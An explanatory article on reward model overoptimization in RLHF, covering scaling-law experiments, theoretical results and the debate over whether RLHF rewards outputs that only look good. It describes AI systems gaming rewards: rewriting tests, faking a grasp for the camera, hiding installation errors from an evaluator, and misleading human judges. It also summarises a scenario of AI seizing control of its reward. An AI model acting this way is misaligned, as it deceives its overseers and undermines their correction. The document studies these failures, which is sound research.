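# Reward model overoptimization in critiques of RLHF as an alignment strategy

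## What reward model overoptimization is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on tasks where people can recognise a good result more easily than they can write a rule for it. People compare the system's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Reward model overoptimization is a failure in which, past some point in training, the predicted score keeps rising while the quality of the outputs falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

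Some critics of RLHF cite overoptimization as a reason the method cannot align AI systems (make them do what people intend) once the systems are more capable than the people judging them. Defenders consider it a manageable engineering problem. Which view is right depends on what goes wrong in training and what the experiments measured.

### The three steps of RLHF

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used RLHF to teach language models to summarize Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used nearly the same procedure to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions. Their labelers preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

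The procedure begins with an evaluator, usually a paid labeler, comparing two outputs for the same prompt and picking the better one. These judgements are noisy. In the summarization project, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

Next comes the reward model, written r, which takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability:

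P(evaluator prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts r so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices the evaluators made. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a score of zero has no special meaning.

The last step trains the policy, meaning the AI model itself, seen as a distribution π over outputs for each prompt. Training starts from an initial policy π₀ and seeks the π that maximizes

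average r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting point π₀. It is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over outputs drawn from π. The coefficient λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. If the policy can represent any distribution over outputs, the objective has an exact solution, in which the new probability of each output is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ), so a small λ means strong optimization for reward.

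### How the score and the quality come apart

An example adapted from Gans (2026), *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, has three possible outputs. A good answer has true quality 0.9, a fair answer 0.6 and a poor answer 0.4. The initial policy produces the good and fair answers with probability 0.49 each and the poor one with probability 0.02. The reward is 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × a spurious score, which is 1 for the poor answer and 0 for the others. The rewards are therefore 0.54 for the good answer, 0.36 for the fair one and 0.64 for the poor one. The exact solution gives the following.

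| λ | Good | Fair | Poor | Mean reward | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.454 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.525 | 0.818 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.559 | 0.780 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.626 | 0.471 |

Mean reward rises all the way down the table, while mean quality rises and then drops well below its starting value. At first, most of the gain is a real improvement that comes from moving probability from the fair answer to the good one. Once the fair answer has nearly vanished, the reward can rise further only by replacing good answers with poor ones. The poor answer starts out about 25 times rarer than the good one, but its reward is 0.1 higher. Exponential weighting turns that difference into a 2.7-fold increase in its relative odds at λ = 0.1 and a 148-fold increase at λ = 0.02, which is enough to overcome its initial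 rarity. With Gans's spurious scores (0.2, 0.3 and 1.0), the difference in reward is only 0.02, so quality falls later. Mean quality is still 0.850 at λ = 0.02 and drops to 0.555 at λ = 0.005.

A check of the reward model before training would have given little cause for concern. Reward and quality have a correlation of 0.82 across the initial policy's outputs, and the flaw is in how the model scores an output that the policy produces only one time in fifty.

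Overoptimization is optimizing a policy past the point where the true objective starts to fall, even though the proxy reward (the score the policy trains on) keeps rising. It resembles overfitting, but Lambert distinguishes the two in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, judged by the same measure. An overoptimized policy earns more reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but the reward no longer tracks the true objective. Testing the policy on new prompts therefore won't reveal the problem if the same reward model does the grading. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that help no more than short ones, and rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

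Reward hacking is the wider term for scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), also includes coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work, which can happen without a learned reward model. Formal definitions vary. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward below the base policy's. In the table, the policy at λ = 0.05 is overoptimized because it is past the peak, but it is not yet reward hacking by this definition because it still beats the untrained policy. The policy at λ = 0.02 is both overoptimized and reward hacking.

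Almost any proxy can be overoptimized in principle. Skalse et al. (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. So for almost any learned reward, some policy change will raise it while lowering the true reward. How far a policy can be safely optimized before this happens is an empirical question.

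### Measuring the curve

Stiennon and colleagues had already observed the effect with human raters: when they optimized hard enough, the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with people's preferences. Measuring how preferences change across the full range of optimization is expensive because it takes so many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing the human raters with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

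They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n has a known KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold reward set to zero at the start, the fitted laws are:

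Best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The values of α and β differ by method and reward model. Roughly, α gives the initial rate of improvement and β the strength of the effect that later reverses it. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning formula peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues do not expect it to hold near the start. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the formula predicted the gold scores well.

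The laws describe averages over many prompts, and results on a single prompt are much less regular. For example, one policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, which the proxy scored far higher than the sponge but the gold model scored at −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

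Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to the policy moving to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, for which the patterns in that data no longer hold. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, and a proxy that has learned this pattern will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random error in the proxy would not be enough to make the gold reward fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting outputs for a high proxy reward then selects partly for noise, and the share of the proxy's gain that is real equals Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, half the apparent gain is real. The share is always positive, so more optimization would always help at least a little.

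Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant as the proxy grew while β shrank smoothly, so the peak came later and was higher. More data also helped above about 2,000 comparisons; below that, the proxies barely beat chance. Training on four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but repeating the same comparisons four times gave none.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow. In their theoretical model, squaring the number of comparisons multiplies the achievable gain by only about 1.4. A plain logarithm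 fits almost equally well for their smallest proxy, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

Policy size had little effect on how quickly overoptimization set in. A 6-billion-parameter policy performed better at the start than a 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. This is mild evidence against the idea that more capable policies exploit a given reward model faster. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards. Gao and colleagues also warn that their scaling laws may not hold for systems able to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

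The KL penalty is standard practice, but it did not change the gold reward at any given KL divergence. It made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping training early would have done. The team cautions that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimization across methods, because reinforcement learning reaches the same proxy reward as best-of-n only at a much larger KL divergence.

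The rise and fall has since appeared in different set-ups. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning law also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's verdicts stand in for the gold reward. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so there is little reason to attach much theoretical significance to the logarithm in the formula. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter policy against a proxy that agreed with a held-out gold model on 85.7% of pairs. With both PPO and GRPO, a newer algorithm of the same family, the proxy and gold scores still diverged as the policy moved away from its starting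 point.

### Two errors in one score

The distance between a reward model's score and the true quality of an output has two parts:

score − quality = (score − evaluator's judgement) + (evaluator's judgement − quality)

The first bracket is reward-model error, the difference between the reward model's score and the score the evaluator would have given. The second is evaluator error, the difference between what the evaluator approves of and what is actually good.

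The poor answer's undeserved point in the table above could have two causes. The reward model's training data may have included no answers of that kind. If so, evaluators who saw the answer would mark it down, and retraining on their judgments, as iterated RLHF does, would correct the score. Or the evaluators may like the poor answer themselves because it looks better than it is. The reward model then predicts their judgments correctly, and new comparisons would support the same wrong score.

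Experiments with gold models measure only reward-model error. In Gao and colleagues' setup, the gold model serves as the evaluator, both supplying the labels and grading the final outputs, so evaluator error is zero by construction. They name this as the main limitation of their work and describe the mismatch between labels and human intent as a further source of overoptimization. The limitation remains with human raters if the same kind of rater both labels the data and grades the result, as in the summarization project. If the gold reward rose throughout training, that would show only that the policy was improving by the evaluator's standard.

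## Errors in the reward model: fundamental or manageable?

Reward-model error is the part of the problem that experiments have measured, and researchers disagree about how far it limits RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveys the method's known problems. The survey covers over 250 papers, according to the team's announcement, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*.

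The survey sorts the problems by whether they arise in collecting human feedback, training the reward model, training the policy, or training the reward model and policy together. It also labels each problem tractable, meaning that better methods could solve it within RLHF, or fundamental, meaning that overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. It labels 10 of the 23 problems fundamental, including four of the five that concern the reward model. The survey calls the distinction soft and several of its own classifications marginal.

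Casper and colleagues list overoptimization among both the fundamental and the tractable problems. Under the fundamental problem "Optimizing for an imperfect reward proxy leads to reward hacking", they argue that reward models inevitably differ from the people they imitate, and that strong optimization for an imperfect measure tends to produce poor performance on the real goal. A tractable problem, about when to collect data, involves much the same process. If a team trains the reward model once and then optimizes the policy, the reward model will be inaccurate on the unfamiliar outputs that the policy learns to produce. They note that developers usually solve this by collecting fresh preference labels after some policy training. Collecting them too often wastes information, and waiting too long lets the policy reach outputs that the reward model scores unreliably. Both entries cite the scaling-law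 experiments of Gao and colleagues.

In an appendix, Casper and colleagues explain that they label the timing problem tractable because better training methods can address it. They label reward hacking fundamental because, with an imperfect reward model, it "will always be a possibility". They say some imperfection is unavoidable because no finite sample can perfectly represent an unlimited range of outputs, but that better sampling can and should reduce the resulting errors in practice.

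Errors in the reward model can be both fundamental and manageable. No version of RLHF can rule out reward hacking, but how much of it occurs depends on how a team runs the training. The fact that hacking is always possible is a strong objection to RLHF as an alignment strategy only if the hacking is also likely to be severe.

### What the theorems assume

Casper and colleagues cite two theoretical papers to show that reward hacking is the normal result of optimizing a proxy. In one, Skalse and colleagues prove that almost any proxy is hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

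Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point of true reward. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If every policy cleans a fixed set of rooms, switching to one with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward. It can, however, if policies may involve random choices. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, while a robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. Still, any policy that maximizes this proxy cleans at least two of the three rooms.

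The theorem proves that a harmful change exists, but not that training would find it or that the harm would be large. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and call their definition arguably too strict. The theorem still applies, however, when the only policies considered have a nearly maximal proxy reward. Developers who continue to optimize a reward must therefore prevent hacking by restricting the available policies or limiting the optimization.

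Positive results are possible under a less demanding standard. *Correlated Proxies* counts a reward function as hackable only if optimizing it leaves the policy worse than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the reward functions its method repairs are not hackable in this sense.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) does derive severe losses, but from stronger assumptions. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a robot maximizes a proxy that depends on only J < L of them. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. The robot can keep raising the proxy by taking resources from an attribute the proxy omits. With diminishing returns, each further gain adds less to the person's utility and each further loss subtracts more,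 so utility eventually falls below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the paper's example, a recommender system optimizes advertising revenue and engagement quality. It creates value at first, then loses more in content diversity and community well-being than it gains.

This theorem applies only when a robot indefinitely optimizes a fixed proxy that omits something entirely. RLHF normally stops optimizing much sooner. A reward model trained on overall judgements can also respond, if imperfectly, to anything evaluators notice.

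Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a result that supports the defenders. If the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently matter most, utility keeps rising until the most important attribute left out of the proxy matters as much as those in it. The guarantee requires a robot that wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and leaves the person able to change the proxy. If the robot may waste resources, the safest course in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Collecting fresh labels in RLHF resembles updating the proxy, but the proof assumes that the person knows what matters most at each point, so it does not cover evaluator error.

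### How much optimization the reward must withstand

If reward hacking is always possible, rewards can still be compared by how much optimization they withstand before the results turn bad. Defenders argue that RLHF is progress by this measure. Researchers wrote reward functions by hand for Atari games and StarCraft, but on open-ended tasks hand-written rewards would fail quickly, and rewards learned from human judgements withstand more optimization. Casper and colleagues agree that RLHF can reduce reward hacking compared with hand-written rewards. Some critics reply that training on approval is one of the oldest ideas in reinforcement learning, familiar from animal training, and that improving on a hard-coded formula is a low standard.

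The larger disagreement is about how much optimization future systems will need. Making a chatbot somewhat more helpful takes relatively little, but training a system to automate most alignment research could take far more, and it is unclear whether any learned reward would remain reliable under that much optimization. More capable systems may also be better at exploiting errors in the reward. Casper and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hacking became more likely as agents became more capable. Those experiments used rewards that the researchers had constructed by hand, and Skalse and colleagues report that hacking occurred in five of the nine settings. Gao and colleagues, using learned reward models, found that policy size had little effect on overoptimization.

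### KL penalties

A KL penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors, but it limits how far the policy can move to exploit them. Casper and colleagues note that language models trained without one often learn to produce nonsense. This is evidence both that strong optimization is dangerous and that a simple penalty prevents its worst effects.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured what happens under a standard penalty. They trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters from two families of open models, Qwen and Llama, against reward models from the same families. The reward models predicted about 80% of held-out comparisons correctly. The average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models served as the gold reward. After putting all the scores on a common scale, the team calculated how much of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward:

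unsupported share = 1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward)

A share of 0% means the whole gain is real, and a share above 100% means quality has fallen. After 600 training steps, the share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the pairing of policy and reward model. In one run it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, because the proxy reward kept climbing after the gold reward levelled off.

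However, the gold reward fell only slightly, never more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. The team attributes the plateau to the KL penalty, which had a coefficient of 0.005. In single runs with other coefficients, the reward fell by 0.067 at 0.001 and by no more than 0.007 at 0.01 and 0.05. On this evidence, overoptimization under a normal penalty usually just wastes training, at least as far as average quality is concerned.

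The average gold reward stayed stable while particular behaviours changed greatly. Wang and colleagues asked the policies about studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen reward model, which favoured confident details, invented an answer in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained against the Llama reward model invented answers much less often, but they also stopped answering most ordinary factual questions. They left 67% and 98% unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, and typically explained how to look the answer up instead. Such questions were rare in the training prompts, so the average gold reward barely reflected either failure.

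A KL penalty can also fail for a mathematical reason, as Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024. The failure occurs when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough. Consider a policy that copies the initial policy 99% of the time and otherwise produces only outputs that score above a high threshold t. If the initial policy exceeds t with probability q, then

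KL divergence ≤ 0.01 × log(1/q), and gain in mean reward ≈ 0.01 × t or more.

Suppose the reward has a heavy tail, so that the reference policy's outputs exceed a reward of t with probability q = 1/t². By producing outputs above t = 10,000 more often, the trained policy can raise its mean reward by at least 100 points at a KL divergence below 0.2. With a light tail, q = exp(−t), the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 100. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy can keep raising t while producing the extreme outputs less often, so that its mean reward approaches infinity and its KL divergence approaches zero. No KL penalty coefficient is large enough to prevent this. If the reward model's errors are also unrelated to quality, the extreme outputs are ordinary ones scored far too highly, so the policy gets a huge reward without improving.

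Kwa and colleagues found that the open reward models they tested had errors consistent with light tails. Their theorem therefore does not explain the overoptimization seen in current experiments, but it implies that a penalty that works for one reward model may not work for another.

### Better reward models

Developers can also try to make the reward harder to exploit. An ensemble combines several reward models and scores each output by their mean or, more cautiously, by their minimum. Under the minimum, an output scores high only if every model scores it high, so a mistake made by only one model isn't rewarded. Mistakes that all the models share are still rewarded, and Wang and colleagues point to earlier findings that reward models with the same pretraining make correlated errors.

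Their own ensemble, which took the minimum of two reward models with different pretraining, did worse than a single model. Language model judges preferred its answers to the initial policy's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% after ordinary training. Its answers also grew to 728 tokens. A length penalty did no better, at 60.4%. These figures come from only two runs of each method on small models, so they are weak evidence against ensembles in general, but they show that a fix that looks cautious can lower quality.

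More training data had a clearer benefit. With best-of-n sampling at n = 64, the unsupported share of the gain fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. All three datasets are larger than the roughly 2,000 comparisons at which Gao and colleagues began to see a clear benefit from more data.

Testing a fix properly can take a long training run. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made controlled changes to a reward model and predicted the effect of each from samples taken before training. The predicted ranking of the changes closely matched their effect on the gap between proxy and gold reward over the first 30 steps (rank correlation 0.94). By step 200 the ranking had reversed. Three real upgrades to the reward model kept their order, so early results are not always misleading, but a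 developer who relies on a short trial could choose the wrong fix.

### Fresh labels

The most direct remedy for reward-model error is to ask evaluators about the outputs the policy has started to produce. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic describe updating their reward models and policies about once a week with new human comparisons. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi credit Bai's team with first using this iterated approach, and say the team adopted it because their reward models were unreliable at high scores, where data was scarce.

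Wolf and colleagues tested how well the approach controls overoptimization. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labellers. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the team trained a new reward model and optimized the policy for 6,000 steps. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

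In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. This is much worse than the plateau in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. A likely reason is the low KL coefficient of 0.0001, although differences in models and reward scales prevent an exact comparison. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even at high KL divergence.

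The details of the procedure mattered a great deal:

| Choice | Best option | What happened with the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | All rounds pooled | Using only the latest round, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, helped less |
| Reward to optimize | Latest reward model alone | Averaging reward models or their weights brought little gain at 70 million parameters |
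| Starting point for the policy | The original policy in every round | Policies continued from an overoptimized one recovered poorly |

Pooling increases the compute needed to train the reward model with every round. Ensembles were more competitive when the reward models were larger, and their results approached those of pooling by the fourth round.

Restarting the policy made the largest difference to stability. When the team continued training the previous policy instead, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its mean gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. By then its outputs had lost much of their variety. Starting from weights between the previous policy's initial and final ones gave steady improvement but could not recover the most badly overoptimized runs. Casper and colleagues had warned that once a policy stops producing varied outputs, new comparisons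 contain few better alternatives for the reward model to learn from. Restarting avoids this problem but discards the policy's progress.

Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after four under every configuration. Even in later rounds, the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. This fits both of the survey's categories, since fresh preference labels reduced a collapse to a small residual error but did not eliminate it.

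Collecting new labels is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to keep the reward model up to date. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the reward model access to the policy's internal activations and retrain a small part of it at every step, without new labels. Compared with ordinary training, this raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot answers, and by 6.3 points on summarization. However, the training pairs consist of the outputs that the reward model itself scores highest and lowest, so if it wrongly puts a bad output at the top, the update reinforces the mistake. The method can help a reward model apply what it has learned to a changing policy, but it adds no information about what evaluators think of the new outputs.

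Another option is to check only some of the outputs. Wang and colleagues tested random audits, in which an output received its gold score instead of its proxy score, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set amount. They varied how often they audited while holding the expected penalty constant. Auditing 20% of outputs with a mild penalty raised the judges' preference for the trained policy from 66.6% without audits to 71.4%. Auditing 2% with a penalty ten times as large raised it to only 67.2%, partly because a few heavily penalized outputs dominated the training updates. Audits therefore improved quality without a gold score for every output, but they had to be fairly frequent.

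In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, gold models provided both the audits and the new labels, so these results, like those of Gao and colleagues, leave out evaluator error by design.

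## Errors in human judgement: the argument that RLHF rewards looking good

A reward model that predicted its evaluators perfectly would still reward every mistake they make. Critics who doubt that RLHF can align systems more capable than their evaluators rely mainly on this evaluator error. Their argument has five premises:

1. RLHF trains a policy to win its evaluators' approval.
2. Evaluators sometimes approve of bad outputs because the outputs look good.
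3. Optimization finds such outputs.
4. As systems become more capable than their evaluators, such outputs become more common and the errors in them more serious.
5. Fresh labels from the same evaluators repeat the mistake.

If all five premises hold, RLHF eventually trains capable systems to look good at the expense of being good, and a better reward model doesn't help. Few people dispute that RLHF optimizes for approval or that evaluators make mistakes. Casper and colleagues include among the fundamental problems that people judge difficult tasks poorly and that outputs can mislead them. The disagreement is mostly about how readily optimization finds these mistakes and whether developers can correct them in time.

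### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an account of early RLHF on simulated robots and video games, provides the standard illustration. One person taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by making about 900 choices between pairs of short clips, which took less than an hour. Another robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

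In an OpenAI experiment, a robot learned to appear to grasp an object without grasping it, even though the algorithm kept requesting new comparisons throughout training. The new comparisons didn't correct the error because evaluators judged them from the same camera angle. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. The fix was simple because anyone with a better view can tell a real grasp from a fake one. Critics expect that evaluators will have no such view of the work of very capable systems.

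Ajeya Cotra applied the argument to advanced systems in a 2022 essay. In her scenario, as summarized in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, systems trained on human feedback learn to optimize measured quality instead of actual quality. They eventually take control of whatever determines their reward and defend that control against people. The five premises imply only that training favours outputs people overrate. Her conclusion also requires that systems pursue a high score as a goal of their own and are able to overpower their developers.

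### Does RLHF hide problems?

Some critics think RLHF is worse than inadequate, because it undermines trial and error. Engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong and fix it, which works only for faults they can see. The critics compare RLHF to a software executive who pays programmers a bonus when fewer error messages reach the management dashboard. The programmers fix some bugs, but they also stop the software from reporting others. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have as much trouble as before. In the same way, RLHF removes the faults that evaluators notice and leaves, or even favours, the ones they overlook. This requires neither great ability nor any intention to deceive on the policy's part, because training selects for outputs that evaluators approve of.

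Other researchers reply that the critics treat trial and error as either working or failing. In their view, RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, so it could still make the difference between failure and success. The critics answer that companies will train away visible problems anyway, for commercial reasons. Research on RLHF would then matter only if ordinary product development fell just short of producing safe systems, which they consider unlikely. Their opponents think such intermediate cases are quite likely, and that finding RLHF's failures early also helps researchers develop better methods.

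The reply is right that the balance is a matter of degree. How much RLHF hides depends on how many faults evaluators miss and on whether developers can find them another way. An executive who also reads customer complaints would soon discover the silent failures. But the balance can worsen with further training, as it did in the three-answer example once little real improvement was left.

### What follows from partial observation

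Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a version of the argument for a setting where the policy sees everything that happens but the evaluator sees only some observations, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what could have produced those observations and judges by the expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns the evaluator's estimates exactly, up to a constant that makes no difference, so there is no reward-model error and only evaluator error remains.

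Let J be the average true value of what a policy does and J_obs the average value that the evaluator estimates. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates, counting underestimates as zero, and E⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates, counting overestimates as zero. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

RLHF selects a policy that maximizes apparent value, J_obs. Suppose this policy does not maximize true value, J, and a policy that does maximize J falls short on J_obs. The selected policy then has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so the difference J_obs − J is larger. That difference equals the evaluator's overestimation minus its underestimation, so the evaluator must overestimate the selected policy more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for cases where a policy gains apparent value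 and the evaluator overestimates it more. They use "overjustification" for cases where a policy loses true value and the evaluator underestimates it less.

In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author, illustrates deceptive inflation and overjustification with a child who has to clean the house. The child might sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. Or he might keep carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents see him working, which is overjustification because the cleaning takes longer and his parents can't watch television in peace.

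In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, while the evaluator sees only the log. To see how the incentive to hide errors arises, suppose that half of all installations succeed. A success is worth 6, a reported failure −5, a hidden failure −9 and no attempt 0. Every successful installation appears in the log. If the log shows neither a success nor an error, the evaluator believes with probability p that the assistant hid a failure, and otherwise that it made no attempt.

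| Policy | True value | Value the evaluator estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Install and report errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | −1.5 | 3 − 4.5p |
| Do not install | 0 | −9p |

At p = 0.5, hiding errors appears to be worth 0.75, so RLHF favours it over honest reporting. When p exceeds 5/9, honest reporting appears better. In the paper's simulations of this example, the assistant's behaviour switched exactly at the predicted threshold. In a companion example, an overly distrustful evaluator leads the assistant to fill the log with details that the evaluator would rather not read, to prove that it did the work.

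The theorem requires that each state always produce the same observation and that evaluators choose according to expected value, with a standard form of random error. It also assumes that RLHF's preferred policy is not truly the best one, and it doesn't quantify the loss. It doesn't guarantee deception, since overjustification alone would satisfy it. Emmons stresses that the definition of deceptive inflation assumes nothing about an AI's intentions. A policy that learns by trial and error to create false beliefs meets the definition without modelling anyone's mind.

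The theorem also assumes that the evaluator's beliefs are fixed. Lang and colleagues note that an evaluator who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly would make no error on average. In the example, an evaluator who learned that the assistant always attempts the installation would read every silent log as a failure, so hiding errors would no longer increase the assistant's reward. New labels therefore repeat an error only until evaluators realize how the policy is misleading them.

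Training could also take an evaluator's limited view into account. Lang and colleagues tested this on four versions of their examples in which standard RLHF chose the wrong policy. When the learning algorithm was given the evaluator's exact beliefs, it found the best policy in three of them, once by luck. In the fourth, the comparisons did not contain enough information, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant has suppressed error messages. The evaluator's choices therefore can't reveal how much the suppression matters. For complex tasks, nobody knows evaluators' beliefs in nearly this much detail.

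### Testing whether RLHF misleads people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether optimization finds outputs that fool real people. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known correct answers. One task was to answer a two-choice question about a long passage and argue for the answer. The other was to write a program to solve a problem.

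For question answering, the team used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from ChatBotArena, a public website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests, instead of using a learned reward model. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with human ratings at 0.59, almost as well as different people's ratings correlated with each other (0.63).

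New judges then assessed the outputs without knowing which model had produced them. For question answering, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and access to the passage. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted, counting only problems that the models got wrong both before and after training.

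| Training reward | Change in approval | Judges' accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

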